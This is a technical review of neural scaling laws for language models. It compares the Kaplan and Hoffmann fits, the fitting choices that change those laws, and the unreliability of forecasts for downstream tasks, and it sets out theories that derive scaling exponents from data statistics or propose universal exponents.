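The same simulation roughly reproduced Kaplan's exponent for the loss. It gave 0.066 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.069 with the refitted ones when E was left out, as in Kaplan's formulas. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.05 to 0.06.

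In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's law in experiments on two datasets, then obtained Hoffmann's by correcting three things. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the computation in the last layer, had raised the learning rate over a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and had not tuned the training algorithm separately for each model size. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the difference to the way the learning rate falls during training, but both later studies found that this matters little.

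### Decisions that change the law

Few papers give readers enough information to find such problems. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 fitted a quantitative law, but only 28 described how they fitted it, 19 shared their analysis code, and 17 provided measured scores or trained models. Most of the papers trained no model with more than a billion parameters.

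Li and colleagues then fitted scaling laws to three collections of models, changing one decision at a time. Every decision affected the result, though some only in certain collections. Using one learning rate for all model sizes changed the law greatly. A search that started from Hoffmann's published constants returned nearly the same constants, although a wider search found a better fit. Kaplan's two-variable formula fared worst, because fits of it repeatedly gave a single data point as the best amount of training data.

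Perhaps the most worrying choice in fitting a scaling law is which models to include. When Li and colleagues kept only models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted law predicted that the best ratio of tokens to parameters was below 18 for large compute budgets. The predicted ratio was above 22 when they kept only models trained on at least 22 tokens per parameter. A research team that trains models only near the ratio it expects to be best may therefore confirm that expectation even if it is wrong.

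Even a careful search may not single out one law. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for constants that fitted four published datasets at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They extrapolated the resulting laws to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

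Part of this spread comes from poor searching, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better searching does not always remove it. On an artificial dataset, two laws within 1% of the minimum error still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer an algorithm that discards whole regions of possible constants once it shows that none of the constants in them can fit well, then calculates the range of forecasts from all the laws that remain.

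These factors are extremes, and they look smaller as differences in loss. With the refitted constants and Gopher's compute budget, lowering the loss by 0.01 takes about 45% more compute. An accurate forecast of the loss can therefore still give a poor forecast of the compute needed to reach it.

### Formulas and black boxes

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law is the right formula by comparing it with an exponential, a + b·e^(−cx), which also has three constants. They used ordinary text and simpler artificial data. The power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller than the exponential's when the amount of data varied, and 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception, when model size varied.

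The exponential is a weak alternative to test the power law against. It drops from 90% to 10% of its initial height while x grows 22-fold, whereas a power law with an exponent of 0.35 falls by the same factor only when x grows more than 500-fold. The comparison rules out a loss that levels off quickly, but not other curves that bend slowly.

Hoffmann's two-variable formula did less well. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted it to a random 80% of the reconstructed Hoffmann data, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this for 20 random splits. A small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D had about half the mean squared error, so its typical error was about 30% smaller. Kernel regression, a standard method of smooth curve-fitting, did about as well as the network. Barkeshli and colleagues recommend replacing the formula with a network, although this barely changes how the best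 model size grows, from C^0.51 to C^0.48.

The models held out for testing were scattered among those used for fitting, so the test measured how well each method interpolates. People mostly want scaling laws in order to extrapolate, and the test doesn't show that the network would do that better. The network also has no exponent or irreducible loss for a theory to explain, and Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to interpret.

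The network is scientifically useful mainly as a benchmark, because its smaller error suggests that the formula's misfit is not all noise. Kepler similarly gave up a model of Mars's orbit based on circles because it missed Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, and he knew that Brahe was more accurate than that. Some of the formula's misfit may come from the assumption that the size and data terms are separate. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size, α_D mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. However, those fits had many more constants, and their exponents also depended on which stretch of the data they used.

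In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) propose a formula that is between a compact law and a black box. On logarithmic axes, it joins several straight pieces with smooth bends, called breaks. Further terms describe overfitting, performance limits and badly chosen training settings. They fitted the formula to part of the data and tested its predictions at larger scales. For the losses in Hoffmann's study, its typical error was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for Hoffmann's formula. It extrapolated better than every alternative they tried on 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks.

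A close fit by such a formula means little in itself. Caballero and colleagues show that its basic component is equivalent to a neural network with one hidden layer, acting on the logarithms of the inputs, so with enough breaks it can approximate any continuous relationship between positive quantities. The extrapolations are better evidence. Three of the alternatives were simplified versions that are just as flexible in principle, so the full formula's advantage over them must come from the constraints it adds. One constraint is how it combines a helpful effect with a harmful one, as when more training first lowers the loss and then causes overfitting. These constraints are claims about how networks behave that theorists could try to derive.

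The main danger of extrapolation is a break far outside the fitted data, and the formula's flexibility does not make such a break predictable. In a simulation without noise, the formula predicted the curve beyond a break only if some of the fitted points lay close enough to the break.

### From loss to task scores

Developers often want to predict a model's score on a task, which adds a second fitted curve to the first. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They called a task predictable if its score lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, qualified. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

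- **Inverse.** The score gets worse as the loss falls.
- **Nonmonotonic.** The score changes direction along the way.
- **Noisy.** The score improves, but with a lot of scatter.
- **Trendless.** The score shows no clear pattern.
- **Breakthrough.** The score follows an S-shaped curve, with a steep rise that is hard to foresee from the flat part.

Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so the 39% figure depends partly on judgement. Models also improve on noisy and breakthrough tasks, even though these don't count towards the 39%.

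The same task can also fall into different groups in different studies. Ten of the tasks appeared in another study, which used different architectures, prompts and, for some tasks, numbers of answer choices. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the score was nonmonotonic in one study and followed a clean law in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

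The text used to measure the loss also matters. For CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. Lourie and colleagues think better measurement methods may overcome some of these difficulties. Until then, they advise researchers to check that a task scales predictably in their own setting before relying on a forecast.

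## Theories that derive scaling exponents from the data

Hestness and colleagues found almost the same scaling exponent for two quite different word-prediction networks, but an exponent several times larger for speech and images. This suggests that the exponent reflects some structure in the data. Theorists have proposed several candidates for that structure, each with a formula for α_N or α_D.

### The dimension of the data

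A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, but almost no list of 3,072 numbers looks like a photograph. Real photographs vary in fewer ways, such as lighting, viewpoint and subject. If d independent quantities describe all the variation that matters for a task, the data lie on a d-dimensional surface, called the data manifold.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose that a network divides this manifold into small regions and fits a simple function in each. N parameters allow about N regions, so each region has a side of about s = N^(−1/d). A network of ReLU neurons can only fit flat pieces. A flat piece misses a smoothly curved function by an amount proportional to s², which makes the squared error proportional to s⁴. Therefore

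L − E ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d), so α_N ≈ 4/d

The cross-entropy gives the same exponent, because it also grows as the square of small errors in the predicted probabilities. Halving the side length of the regions requires 2^d times as many parameters, so the loss falls slowly as parameters are added when d is large.

To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan used random networks with 2 to 19 inputs as target functions and trained other networks to imitate them. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained network's last hidden layer, and 4/α_N was close to d. When the target was the sum of a function of three inputs and another of six, the exponent matched the dimension of the harder function alone, as the theory predicts, although the data varied in all nine directions.

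The formula also fitted a small image classifier, but it did not fit language, for which it gives only a very loose lower bound on the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies that d is about 53, whereas Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. This is consistent with the theory, because 4/d is strictly a lower bound, and functions with special structure are easier to approximate. However, the formula describes the reducible loss, and 0.076 describes the total loss. Hoffmann's α_N of 0.34 does describe the reducible loss, but it would require a d of about 12. The method for estimating d is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions.

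### When the exponent is 1

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument from parameters to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). Among D random points on a d-dimensional manifold, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is proportional to D^(−1/d). A very large network that interpolates smoothly between its training examples therefore has α_D ≈ 4/d as well. They call this the resolution-limited regime.

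A different exponent appears when researchers increase a resource that is already plentiful. A small network with nearly unlimited data reaches the best loss its size allows. With a finite dataset of D examples, the random choice of examples shifts the network's weights slightly, and the extra loss is proportional to the variance of that shift, which scales as 1/D. A network that is very wide for its dataset approaches its infinite-width loss with a correction of order 1/n, where n is the width. The exponent in this variance-limited regime is 1 regardless of the data, and experiments with several architectures and datasets agreed closely. Because the loss is approaching a plateau set by the scarce resource, an exponent near 1 suggests increasing the scarce resource instead.

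Bahri and colleagues consider the resolution-limited regime closer to how people train networks in practice. Their experiments suggest that its exponent, α_D, depends on the inputs rather than the labels. Merging the 100 categories of an image dataset into fewer, broader ones left α_D unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it strongly. But on standard image datasets, the relation between α_D and the measured dimension was much less clear than for artificial targets.

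### Power laws in, power laws out

The exponent can also come from the data's spectrum, which lists the independent patterns of variation in order of strength. Suppose that the variance of pattern i is λ_i ∝ i^(−(1+a)). In outline, a model with N features captures the N strongest patterns and misses the rest:

missed variance ∝ Σ i^(−(1+a)) over i > N ≈ N^(−a)/a

This gives α_N = a. With D examples in place of N features, α_D = a, as Howard, Jefferson and colleagues found for noiseless labels. Bahri and colleagues show that a is generally proportional to 1/d for smooth functions on a d-dimensional manifold, so the manifold account is a special case of this one.

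Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out what happens when N and D are both limited. Their artificial data have M hidden components with a power-law spectrum. The model receives N random mixtures of these components and fits the labels by linear regression on D examples. With the best choice of ridge, simulations closely follow

L = L₀(1/N + 1/D)^a

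where L₀ is a coefficient. If N equals D, doubling both halves the bracket, and so does making one of them infinite while the other stays fixed. It is therefore best to increase them together.

Maloney and colleagues found approximate power-law spectra in photographs and in Wikipedia text. They also examined how a network could keep improving once it has more features than its input has numbers. A linear layer could not extend the spectrum of the photographs beyond 3,072 patterns, but a ReLU layer could. The formula holds only when M is much larger than N and D. It fails as either approaches M, though they knew of no language model large enough to show this failure.

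The features in this model are random and fixed, so training is lazy. Maloney and colleagues infer from the model's success that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws. That may be true of the power-law form but not of the exponent, since Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scale noticeably better than random ones.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a network learns separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. They call these skills quanta, after Max Planck's discrete packets of energy. Skill i is useful for a fraction p_i ∝ i^(−(1+a)) of predictions, and the network learns the most frequently used skills first. Once it has learned q skills, its reducible loss comes from the predictions that need the others:

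L − E ∝ Σ i^(−(1+a)) over i > q ≈ q^(−a)/a

If every skill takes the same number of parameters, q is proportional to N and α_N = a. If learning a skill takes a fixed number τ of relevant examples, the last skill learned satisfies D × p_q = τ. Then q ∝ D^(1/(1+a)), which gives α_D = a/(1+a).

This account explains how a smooth scaling law could coexist with abilities that appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated it with 500 artificial tasks. Each task is to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contain an odd number of 1s, and the tasks' frequencies follow a power law with a = 0.4. Networks learned individual tasks abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly, roughly with the predicted exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data.

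The evidence from language models is weaker. The formulas imply that α_D is always smaller than α_N, but Kaplan and colleagues measured α_D as 0.095 and α_N as 0.076. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published agree with the predicted order, but refitting them reverses it. Sharma and Kaplan note that the exponents for data are slightly larger than those for model size in almost all the studies they cite.

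Michaud and colleagues also tried to measure the skill frequencies directly. They took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted confidently and grouped those whose loss depended on the parameters in a similar way. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The measured α_N of 0.083 implies that group size should scale as rank to the power −1.08, and the measured power was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Any *a* from 0.04 to 0.44 would fit, and that range includes most exponents reported for language. Most tokens became easier to predict gradually, over several model sizes, which the theory can explain only if most predictions draw on many skills.

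### What each formula requires

To calculate an exponent from any of these theories, one first needs a number that describes the data.

| Account | Exponents | What one must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | α_N ≈ α_D ≈ 4/d | the dimension d, estimated from a trained network's signals |
| Random features | α_N = α_D = a | the spectrum of the data, for a given choice of features |
| Quantization | α_N = a, α_D = a/(1+a) | how often text calls for each skill |

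The last two also assume that the spectrum or the skill frequencies follow a power law. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, uses percolation theory to suggest why they might. Randomly filling the sites of a grid at low density produces only small clusters. Above a critical density, one giant cluster spans the grid. At the critical density, the cluster sizes follow a power law.

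In Brill's model the sites are possible inputs, and a network can use one function for a whole cluster. At the critical density the clusters correspond to skills, and above it the giant cluster corresponds to a single data manifold. For data with six or more dimensions, percolation theory fixes *a* at 1. That makes α_D about 1/2 for ReLU networks, well above the usual values for language. Brill tested the model only on toy data.

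In ordinary text, a token's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank (Zipf's law). *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) uses the exponent of this power law, which can be measured by counting tokens, to derive how error falls with width in a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. The predicted curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. But language models use far more than one token of context, and much of what they gain from extra data may come from using more of that context.

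### From the statistics of text to an exponent

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on that gain. The theory predicts α_D for language models from two properties of the training text, without fitting any constant to the curve of loss against data.

One property is how much context helps. Let H_k be the lowest loss that any model could reach by predicting the next token from the previous k. It falls toward the irreducible loss E as k grows, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that

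H_k − E ∝ k^(−γ)

The other property is how strongly tokens k places apart are related. This can be measured with a table that records, for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, how often the second appears k places after the first, minus the frequency expected by chance. The table's largest singular value measures the strength of its strongest pattern. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that this value falls as k^(−β).

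With only D tokens of text, the counted frequencies contain random errors of order D^(−1/2). A model can detect the relation between tokens at distance k only if

k^(−β) > constant × D^(−1/2)

The longest distance that satisfies this, the prediction horizon, is

k* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

(A similar comparison of signal and noise gave the number of examples needed for the random hierarchy model.) Suppose that the model gains nothing from tokens beyond the horizon but makes nearly perfect use of those within it. Its loss is then about H at k*, so

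L − E ∝ (k*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)), and α_D = γ/(2β)

More data therefore helps mainly by letting the model use more distant context. The exponent is large when distant context is informative (large γ) and correlations fade slowly (small β).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

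| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α_D | 0.325/1.76 = 0.185 | 0.265/1.88 = 0.141 |
| Range allowing for the errors | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured α_D, five smallest datasets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured α_D, eight smallest datasets | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Measured α_D, twelve smallest datasets | 0.149–0.175 | – |

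For TinyStories, ten times as much data should make the horizon 3.7 times longer and reduce the loss by 35%. For WikiText, the horizon should become 3.4 times longer and the loss should fall by 28%.

The measured exponents come from GPT-2-style transformers with about 100 million parameters, and up to 600 million for WikiText. Cagnetta and colleagues trained separate models on different amounts of text, tuning the settings for each. To make sure that only the amount of data limited performance, they checked whether larger models did better. They then fitted a straight line, on logarithmic axes, to the lowest loss at each amount of data.

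All the measured ranges overlap the predicted ones. For TinyStories, however, the measured exponent falls as the fit includes larger datasets, and with twelve datasets it barely reaches the predicted range. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the prediction to fail when the horizon approaches the longest context the model accepts. The irreducible loss E may also contribute to the decline, because they fitted the total loss without subtracting it.

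The test is still reasonably fair without this subtraction. They also estimated γ from total losses, and if the loss equals H at the horizon, not subtracting E reduces both slopes by the same factor at any given loss. But the exponents in the table describe the total loss, so they are not comparable with Hoffmann's α_D. Most of these models were also trained for 8 to 20 passes through their text, rather than less than one.

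### The collapse of fixed-context losses

The formula for α_D contains only the ratio of γ to β, so doubling both would leave the prediction unchanged. A second test checks the two values separately. Let L_k be a model's average loss on tokens that have exactly k tokens before them. As D grows, L_k starts to benefit from the most distant of these tokens when D reaches a threshold proportional to k^(2β), and it eventually levels off at H_k. Curves for different k should therefore coincide when one plots

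k^γ × L_k against D/k^(2β)

For both collections, the curves lie far apart on ordinary axes and fall close to a single curve after this rescaling. The collapse visibly worsens when β moves outside its error range, or when γ moves outside 0.31 to 0.34 for TinyStories or 0.23 to 0.30 for WikiText. The collapse is stronger evidence than the agreement of two exponents because it involves many curves and neither constant was chosen to improve it. However, Cagnetta and colleagues judged its quality by eye.

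The one exception is a LLaMA-style transformer trained on TinyStories, for which the collapse is sharpest when β is about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. The formula would give an α_D of 0.25 with β at 0.65, but the model's loss curve is compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

### Testing the assumptions

The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within its horizon. If the loss from using them poorly falls as D^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). When δ is smaller, the exponent depends on the network as well as the text. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this for shallow networks and for kernel methods, which use fixed features.

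To check their transformers, they looked at TinyStories losses with up to 12 tokens of context and at least ten times the threshold amount of data. With that much data, the horizon has passed k, so any further improvement must come from better use of nearby tokens. Every δ they measured was larger than 0.185, as the theory requires. Each estimate is sensitive to the limiting loss they subtracted, which they chose to make the remaining points as close to a straight line as possible. They also tested only one type of model on one collection of text.

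Another assumption is that a model cannot use distant tokens until correlations between pairs of tokens stand out from the noise. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a general law. In simple artificial languages, convolutional networks can do better because they apply the same operation at every position. A network with a similar advantage on real text could have a larger α_D than the formula gives.

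Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses L_k of the model trained on the most data, which are upper bounds on H_k. They could not find H_k by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with k. The prediction of α_D therefore relies on a trained model of the same kind as those it describes. In support of the estimate, different architectures gave consistent values of γ, as did a method that looks up matching passages instead of training a network. An earlier estimate from file compression, which used characters instead of tokens and mostly news articles, was 0.23.

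The estimate of γ for WikiText is fragile because it is based on the first three values of L_k, the only ones that had clearly stopped changing as the data grew. Its stated error comes from adding a fourth value, because a line fitted to only three points reveals little about the uncertainty.

A single power law for H_k is an approximation. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) compares a theory of randomly generated grammars with the losses of language models as the context grows. The fits are mostly excellent, but the losses of Qwen and Llama models at first fall faster than a power law, and the curve for Wikipedia bends more sharply than the theory predicts. If γ changes with k, α_D should change with D.

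The correlations in WikiText change slope at a distance of about 32 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues used the slope at shorter distances because the horizon stayed within that range in all their experiments, reaching only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Leading language models, however, train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more. With the WikiText value of β, ten thousand times as much data would extend a horizon of 30 tokens to about 4,000. Nearly all of that increase lies beyond the change in slope, where the measured β no longer applies.

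## Theories in which scaling exponents do not depend on the data

Most of these theories trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data, such as in word frequencies or correlations between distant tokens. In January 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss would still follow a power law if the data contained none.

### Random walks on random graphs

The training text comes from a random walk on a graph of 8,192 nodes, in which 53,292 edges join random pairs of nodes. Each node has about 13 neighbours on average. The walker starts at one node and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen neighbour, and each node it visits becomes one token. The number of neighbours varies little between nodes, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially, so neither follows a power law. The tokens also have no obvious data manifold.

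Two-layer transformers learned to predict the next node. Their test loss minus a fitted irreducible loss E fell as a power law in both N and D.

| Graph | Power law in the data | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges | no | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random, 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges | no | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random, 50,000 nodes and 2 million edges | no | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Scale-free, 8,192 nodes and 49,131 edges | yes | 0.82 | 0.74 |

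In a scale-free graph, the number of neighbours per node follows a power law, so a few nodes have very many. α_D was nearly the same for this graph as for the random graph of the same size.

The power law in D is less surprising than it looks. A simple program could learn the task by counting how often each neighbour follows each node. For a node with k neighbours that appears t times, random errors in the counts add about (k − 1)/2t to the loss. Averaged over the whole walk on the 8,192-node random graph, this gives

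L − E ≈ (2 × edges − nodes)/2D ≈ 49,000/D

Counting alone therefore gives α_D = 1, as in the variance-limited regime of Bahri and colleagues. But the argument does not involve the number of parameters N, so the power law in N needs another explanation. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws may develop in the network's internal signals, or that gradient descent finds good solutions more easily in larger networks.

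The experiment shows that the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. The exponents varied widely from graph to graph, so the experiment does not show that they are independent of the data.

Barkeshli and colleagues also simplified real language in stages. They trained two-layer transformers on educational web pages, on text generated by small transformers trained on those pages, and on text from a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one.

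| Training text | Estimated E | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Written by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Written by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

As the text became more like real language, α_N fell by half and then levelled off. α_D fell less, from 0.55 to 0.41, and Barkeshli and colleagues describe it as relatively stable at about 0.5.

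### One formula for all language models

In June 2026, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, proposed that the exponents are the same for all current large language models:

L = E + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_n/n + c_ℓ/ℓ

Here τ measures training time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, n is the width and ℓ the depth. The data and the details of the architecture affect the coefficients c_τ, c_n and c_ℓ but not the exponents. Liu and Gore call this neural scaling universality, by analogy with fluids and magnets that share critical exponents. They present it as a hypothesis that needs further testing. Each of the three terms comes from an earlier paper. (This Liu is Yizhou Liu. Ziming Liu, who wrote the essays on the physics of AI, is a co-author of those three papers.)

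### Training time and the softmax

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing by the total. If two logits differ by 5, one token is e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the other. A model that is nearly certain of the next token therefore needs widely spread logits.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied this step in isolation. They trained a one-layer "student" network to reproduce the probabilities given by a fixed "teacher" network. Let s be the standard deviation of the student's logits. Suppose that the student already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to increase s. Most of its remaining loss comes from close calls, where the two highest logits differ by less than about 1. Doubling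 s doubles every gap and so halves the share of close calls. The excess loss is therefore proportional to 1/s, and its slope to 1/s². Gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to the slope:

ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ τ^(1/3) and L − E ∝ 1/s ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Training slows because each improvement weakens the signal that drives the next one. The derivation assumes only that s is already large and that the teacher's probabilities are still much more concentrated than the student's. When the teacher's probabilities are nearly even, the loss falls roughly exponentially instead.

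In simulations with a very certain teacher, the loss fell as s^−1.15 and the slope as s^−2.26. These give a time exponent of 1.15/3.26, or about 0.35. Liu and colleagues also found an exponent of about 1/3 in networks with more layers, in a classifier of handwritten digits, and with data that had power laws built in.

It is less clear that language models meet the derivation's conditions. Liu and colleagues estimate that independent, normally distributed logits would need an s of at least 6.87 to match the certainty of real text, and that the power law starts at about 4.55. Since s must be well above 4.55 and well below the teacher's value, an average of 6.87 leaves only a narrow range, although many tokens are much more predictable than average.

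In the Pythia models, s at first grew roughly as τ^(1/3), then stopped growing while the loss continued to follow the same power law. Liu and colleagues attribute the later drop in loss to changes in the direction of the weights, which their derivation does not cover. A follow-up, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), found growth with an exponent near 1/3 in some of the network's attention operations, but not in the output layer. It also proves that a softmax in a middle layer can produce the same exponent for the final loss, so the proposed cause of the exponent is now in attention rather than the output layer.

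### Width and overlapping features

A language model represents far more features than it has dimensions. Only n directions can be mutually perpendicular in n dimensions, so the features must overlap, which is called superposition. The squared overlap between two random directions is 1/n on average, because the n squared components of a unit vector add up to 1.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that this interference made a toy model's loss proportional to 1/n for many distributions of feature frequencies. It also found strong superposition in four families of open language models, whose losses agreed with the toy model.

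When superposition is weak, however, the network represents only the most frequent features, and the exponent depends on how frequent the remaining features are, much as in the quantization model. The width scaling in Enoch and Dohmatob's bigram model also depends on token frequencies, though its token representations are random and fixed.

The experiments on simplified language are hard to reconcile with a universal 1/n law. Barkeshli and colleagues used the same vocabulary, depth and range of widths for each kind of text, so N depended on n in the same way. If the loss always fell as 1/n, α_N should have been the same for every kind of text, but it ranged from 0.98 to 0.50. One possible explanation is that bigram text, with its high E, does not meet the theory's conditions.

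### Depth and averaging

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the signals that pass through it. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured these updates in Pythia and other models. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers made small updates of similar size for 99.6% of tokens. Deeper models made smaller updates, roughly in inverse proportion to their depth. If each layer performed a distinct step, one would expect easy tokens to stop changing early and deeper models to add new steps at the end.

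Layers that act alike could reduce the loss by averaging. If each of ℓ layers separately approximates the solution to the whole task, and their errors are independent, the error of the average is proportional to 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum the loss grows as the square of the error, so the excess loss is proportional to 1/ℓ.

The layers could instead be short steps along a smooth path. A step of length 1/ℓ has an error of about 1/ℓ², and ℓ independent errors of that size add up to about ℓ^(−3/2). The excess loss then falls as ℓ^−3. Toy networks produced one exponent or the other, depending on the task.

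Liu and colleagues favour averaging because successive updates in language models are only weakly related, and because their fit to Hoffmann's data gave a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. In the toy experiments, however, networks that followed a smooth path also had an exponent near 1 until they were fully trained. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other mechanisms. They also do not explain why the layers should act alike, which *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) tries to explain. According to that paper, earlier theory for simplified, linear attention ties the power law in depth to the spectrum of the data.

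### From width and depth to parameters and compute

A transformer has about 12n²ℓ parameters. If N is fixed, making the network 1% wider means making it 2% shallower, which lowers c_n/n by 1% and raises c_ℓ/ℓ by 2%. At the best shape these changes cancel, so the width term is twice the depth term:

n/ℓ = c_n/(2c_ℓ)

This ratio is the same for every N. The number of parameters then grows as n³, and both terms fall as N^(−1/3).

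When a model sees only fresh text, with a constant learning rate and batch size, τ is proportional to D. The formula becomes

L = E + c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3)

This is Hoffmann's formula with both exponents equal to 1/3. The best N and D therefore both grow as C^(1/2), and the reducible loss falls as (C^(1/2))^(−1/3) = C^(−1/6). The compute exponent of 1/6, or about 0.167, lies between the 0.154 given by Hoffmann's printed constants and the roughly 0.18 given by the refitted ones.

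For Hoffmann's models, Liu and Gore find c_n = 381 and c_ℓ = 2.98, so the best width is about 64 times the depth. Any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%, which agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that shape hardly matters.

### Fits to three families of models

Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their predicted values and fitted the coefficients, then let the exponents vary to check the predictions. They used the Pythia models, Hoffmann's models and Farseer, a collection from a 2025 study of scaling laws.

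| Data | Left out | Exponents when free | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 8 models | first one or two checkpoints of each | time 0.31 to 0.37 (four models) | 0.33 |
| Hoffmann, 245 points | 10 with the least training data | width 0.87 ± 0.06 | 1 |
| | | depth 0.97 ± 0.20 | 1 |
| | | α_D 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Farseer, 404 points | 80 with the highest loss | α_N 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.33 |
| | | α_D 0.349 ± 0.009 | 0.33 |

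Most of these values are close to the predictions, but Farseer's α_N is more than three standard errors too low. The evidence is also weaker for width and depth than for time. For Pythia, Liu and Gore fitted three constants to the limiting losses of only six models, after excluding the two smallest, and they call this part less conclusive. Farseer's models all have the same ratio of width to depth, so fits to their losses cannot separate the two terms.

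Liu and Gore left out some data points because they expect the formula to hold only for large, well-trained models. For the Hoffmann and Farseer data, they chose how many points to remove by minimizing the average standard error of the fitted constants. They calculated this error assuming the predicted exponents, so the method tends to remove points that disagree with those exponents. They used the same reduced data for the fits with free exponents.

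The choice of points affects the fitted exponent. The earlier paper on depth fitted the same formula to about 200 of Hoffmann's points and got α_D = 0.30 ± 0.01, compared with 0.34 ± 0.01 here, a gap several times the stated errors.

### Comparing the two accounts

The formula of Cagnetta and colleagues, γ/(2β), uses the statistics of the text to predict an α_D of 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, whereas universality predicts 0.33 for both. Each account matches its own measurements, but the two sets of experiments differ.

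| Measurement | Passes through the text | E subtracted | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | 8 to 20 | no | 0.15–0.19 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, WikiText | 8 to 20 | no | 0.13–0.17 |
| Liu and Gore, Hoffmann's models | less than one | yes | 0.34 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, two-layer models on web pages | one | yes | 0.41 or 0.51 |

Subtracting E could account for much of the gap, as it did for the compute exponents. Without the subtraction, an exponent of 1/3 would look like 0.185 if 56% of the loss were reducible, and like 0.141 if 42% were. These shares are plausible for small training runs, since Hoffmann's formula gives 35% at a budget of 10^20 operations and a larger share at smaller budgets.

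Such a curve would also bend, with a slope of 0.185 dropping to about 0.12 after a tenfold increase in data. The measured slope for TinyStories does decline as larger datasets are included in the fit. This explanation is an inference, however, and testing it would require refitting the same losses with E included. The predicted exponents might change too, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ without subtracting E. Their formula would give 1/3 only if γ were about 0.59 for TinyStories and 0.63 for WikiText, roughly twice the values they measured.

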